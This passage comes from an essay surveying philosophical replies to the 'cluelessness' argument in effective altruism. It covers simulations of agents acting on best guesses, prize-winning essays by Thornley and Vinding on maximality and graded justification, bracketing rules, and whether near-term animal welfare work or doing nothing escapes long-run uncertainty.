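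DiGiovanni replies that a rule's success in ordinary life doesn't show that it works for the whole future. He says the statistical argument addresses overfitting, not models that leave out what matters most. Still, the record of common-sense rules is good evidence about the consequences people can observe, which include most of those that ordinary decisions depend on.

Another argument, from simplicity, is that an effect that depends on a long chain of steps is less likely than a direct one, so the direct effects may outweigh the indirect ones. DiGiovanni objects that indirect effects may be so numerous that they matter more in total.

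Suppose each extra step halves the probability of an effect but triples the number of possible effects, and that all effects are equally large. The three one-step effects then have a combined weight of 3 × 1/2, or 1.5, and the 243 five-step effects have a combined weight of 243/32, or 7.6. If the effects are all good or all bad, the five-step effects outweigh the one-step ones. But if each is equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the others, they mostly cancel, leaving a typical net size of about 0.9 for the one-step effects and 0.5 for the five-step ones. Whether simple rules still hold therefore depends heavily on whether indirect effects tend to go in the same direction. A shared cause, such as a mistaken belief about how societies develop, could make them do so.

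### Simulated agents that act on best guesses

A more practical reply is that people who act on their best guesses do better than people who refuse to compare. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026), a competition entry, tested this with simulations. The AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, and dan.pandori reports reproducing the results.

In the main simulation, an agent chose 500 times among ten interventions and a safe option worth zero. The interventions' true values came from a bell curve centered on zero, so about half were harmful, and each use gave the agent a noisy measurement. The essay compared four types of agent over 300 runs:

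| Agent | How it chose | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Updated a single set of probabilities and acted on them | About 661 |
| Free-picking | Used a range of probabilities and picked at random among options that no other option clearly beat | About 670 |
| Defaulting | Used the same range but acted only if the worst case was above zero | 0 |
| Random | Picked any intervention at random | Near 0 |

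The free-picking agent did as well as the precise one because its random choices produced information. It began with eleven options it could not rank, and by the hundredth step fewer than two such options remained on average. The defaulting agent never acted, so it never learned. This follows from the setup, since its worst case started below zero and only acting could change it.

None of these interventions had a left tail. The worst of ten would typically lose about 1.5 units a step, and an agent could drop it after a few bad results. An agent that tried action B from the start of this reference 500 times would have a 61% chance of never seeing the harm and so concluding that B was good. The simulation therefore supports learning by doing only where mistakes are frequent, visible and tolerable.

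A second simulation removed the feedback. The agent made one choice with balanced evidence and never saw the result. Across 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such cases.

The last model asks whether to explore an unfamiliar field. Staying in a familiar one yields 1 per step for T steps. The unfamiliar field yields 2 per step if it turns out to be good. If it is bad, a single visit costs 50 and uses up one step, and the agent then goes back. Exploring breaks even when the probability that the field is good is

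p* = 51 / (T + 51).

This is 34% for 100 steps and 9% for 500. In the essay, an agent can say only that the probability lies between 15% and 90%. With 500 steps, exploring has the higher expected value across that whole range, so even the maximality rule recommends it.

If the possible harm from the visit were more than about 87 instead of 50, exploring would no longer win at 15%, and the comparison would be undecided again. DiGiovanni also objects that nobody knows how long the benefits of exploring will last, and that learning some new considerations is much easier than learning all those that determine whether the overall effect is good or bad. dan.pandori replied that the main disagreement is over how much people can learn about long-run effects, which no simulation of this kind can settle.

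### The prize-winning essays

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) makes an argument about randomizing in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. In his example, you are so clueless about a claim X that its probability could be below 1% or above 99%. One action saves 100 people if X is true, another saves 100 if X is false, and a third saves one person for certain. You can also toss a coin to choose between the first two.

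| Option | Expected lives saved if X has a 0.5% probability | If 50% | If 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 if X is true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Save 100 if X is false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save one for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin between the first two | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Neither bet beats saving one person on every distribution, but tossing a coin to choose between them does. By DiGiovanni's own standards, you are therefore justified in c-preferring the coin toss to saving one person. More generally, under standard assumptions, if an action isn't the best available on any distribution in the set, some random mixture of other actions beats it on all of them. Thornley concludes that people should avoid such actions and choose one that is uniquely best on at least one distribution.

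It is hard to tell which real actions the rule excludes. Thornley gave the example of a $5 donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, arguing that no amount of reflection could show that $5 was better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A reader pointed out that $5 might not be better than those amounts without being worse than them, and Thornley conceded that the test does not work. The remaining test is whether reflection could lead you to judge an action at least as good as every other available one, which is much harder to determine.

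The rule also does little to protect against left tails. Suppose the only options are to save 60 people for certain, or to take a bet that saves 100 if X is true and kills 1,000 if X is false. At a 99.5% probability of X, the bet saves a net 94.5 lives in expectation and is uniquely best, so Thornley's rule permits it. At 0.5%, it loses about 995. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, raised the general concern that an action can be best on one distribution and terrible on another.

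Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, attacks the maximality rule itself. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding, 2026), he considers an action whose expected value lies between a tiny loss and a gain of 1,000,000. The maximality rule leaves the choice between this action and doing nothing undecided, because a single distribution has a veto. An arbitrarily small piece of evidence that removes the tiny loss then turns indecision into a firm preference. Vinding finds both results implausible and proposes that one action can be better than another to a degree. One of his example measures is

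difference between the midpoints of the two ranges / sum of their half-widths.

For action B after 300 clean trials, the rule of three gives a range of expected values from −18.8 to +1.2. Dividing the midpoint, −8.8, by the half-width, 10, gives B a score of −0.88 relative to doing nothing, which counts strongly against it. After 3,000 clean trials, the range is −0.8 to +1.2 and the score is +0.2. Both cases are undecided under the maximality rule, which discards information that the score uses. But the sign of the score depends on where the evaluator sets the edge of the range, and it flips when the highest reasonable probability of harm is about 1 in 830. Clifton's main objection is that these edges are hopelessly vague for impartial altruism.

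He also objects that adding the same background effect to both options can reverse the ranking. Vinding gave an example with four distributions:

| Option | Expected value on each distribution | Midpoint of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Project P | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| Project Q | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −1 |
| P plus the background effect | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −1 |
| Q plus the background effect | −1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

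P ranks above Q, but the ranking reverses once both include a background effect that neither project influences. Vinding thinks this reversal may be defensible, since the background effect changes which distribution is the worst case for each project. But it is a serious drawback in a measure meant to compare what the projects themselves achieve. Vinding does not firmly endorse this measure, and other graded measures might avoid the problem.

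The other second-place essay, *Bottom-up bracketing*, is by someone who writes as Impartial Partially. Bracketing means basing a decision only on the consequences you are not clueless about. In the bottom-up version, you add up the effects on each person who would clearly gain or clearly lose, and ignore everyone else. In the top-down version, you look for the largest group whose total gain or loss is clear.

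The top-down and bottom-up versions can disagree. Suppose an action leaves Ana 1 unit worse off, gives Ben x and gives Carl 10 − x, where x could be anything from −100 to +100. Nobody can tell whether Ben or Carl will gain, but together they certainly gain 10. Under the top-down version, we count all three people, get a total of +9 and approve the action. Under the bottom-up version, we count only Ana and reject it. One can defend the bottom-up version on the grounds that moral reasons come from individuals, and only Ana has a clear complaint. This position is coherent but hard to accept for anyone who wants to do the most good in total.

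*Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the three judges saw some promise in the winning essays but had not significantly changed their minds, and that they withheld the large prize. Mogensen doubted that the bottom-up rule gives clear answers when an action changes which people will exist. DiGiovanni was persuaded to view the rule more favorably but doubts that it can guide real choices, because a donation for bed nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

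The judges' verdict is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was judging replies to his own work, and Mogensen and Clifton had both published on how to respond to cluelessness. The judges' specific objections are more useful, since anyone can check them.

### Does near-term animal welfare work escape the problem?

A campaign for better hen housing has effects that people can observe within a few years, and it largely avoids the famine risk that comes with eating fewer animals. But it may also change food prices, land use, wild animal populations and how future societies treat animals. The invented figures below show how whether the campaign seems good can depend on which effects are counted.

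| Consequences counted | Indirect effects | Expected value of the campaign | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hens in the campaign | None | +100 | Good |
| All people and animals for ten years | −40 to +60 | +60 to +160 | Good |
| Everyone affected, for all time | −1 million to +1 million | −999,900 to +1,000,100 | Undecided |

The campaign scores 0.0001 on Vinding's measure in the last row, and that score is positive only because the invented range of indirect effects is exactly symmetric. The campaign is robust within a limited scope, and the dispute is over whether an altruist may limit it.

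DiGiovanni acknowledges that bracketing seems to favor near-term welfare, which would already be a large change for many effective altruists. But he doubts there is a principled way to decide which effects to bracket. A donor can say that bed nets clearly save lives now and that their other effects are unclear. The same donor could also say that the donation clearly makes a future with vast numbers of happy people slightly less likely, and count the lives saved now among the unclear effects. The second grouping seems contrived, but explaining what is wrong with it requires a theory of which groupings are legitimate.

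One commenter replied that people rightly help a stranger in torment without working out whether this reduces suffering across all of time. DiGiovanni agrees that compassion can be a reason to act. He objects only to claiming that such an act reduces suffering overall, because its distant effects may increase or decrease suffering by much more than the act itself relieves. His argument therefore applies to animal welfare work when the work is justified as making the whole future better, but not when it aims to help particular animals or if some form of bracketing is sound.

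### Why the doubt does not favor doing nothing

The value of doing nothing is just as uncertain as the value of acting, so being unable to rule out unknown harms is not enough reason to hold back. Refusing a project has a left tail too, made up of the unknown benefits that would be lost. If acting is worth between −990 and +1,010 compared with not acting, then not acting is worth between −1,010 and +990 compared with acting.

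Keeping the type 2 polio vaccine in use had its own risks. DiGiovanni thinks even saving money for later can backfire if others copy the saver and miss an urgent opportunity. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* also points out that doing nothing is itself an action, although its direct effect on the surroundings is relatively small. This might justify caution where damage is local and irreversible, but it doesn't show that the effects over all time are smaller.

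DiGiovanni says he never recommended inaction. In his view, impartial altruism gives no reason to prefer any option, including doing nothing, so people have to decide on other grounds, such as honesty, compassion and loyalty. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, he accepts that the maximality rule permits a counterintuitively wide range of actions, but he attributes this to the enormous scope of impartial altruism rather than to the rule.

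### A particular tail and the claim about every tail

Two claims are easy to confuse in this dispute. The first is that a particular rare harm may turn a particular action from good to bad on balance. Evaluators can investigate this with a break-even calculation, as in the earlier cases. The answer applies only to that action and may remain uncertain, but research can reduce the uncertainty.

The other claim is that unknown tails leave every comparison undecided. It concerns which beliefs are justified, and it depends on DiGiovanni's standard for justification as well as on facts about the world. Finding one more overlooked harm, or ruling one out, doesn't settle it. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* similarly distinguishes between questions being hard to answer and the much stronger claim that nobody can realistically form a reasonable judgment about them, however carefully they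 investigate. It calls full cluelessness a premature conclusion.

That criticism is fair to the extent that the third premise rests on the past. Past reversals of verdicts are a good reason to expect more, but they do not show how many remain or that they will leave every comparison undecided. But the possibility of further research does not justify a confident verdict today.

Part of the third premise can also be investigated. DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where people have discovered crucial considerations at different rates, to see which methods stay accurate as such discoveries become more frequent.
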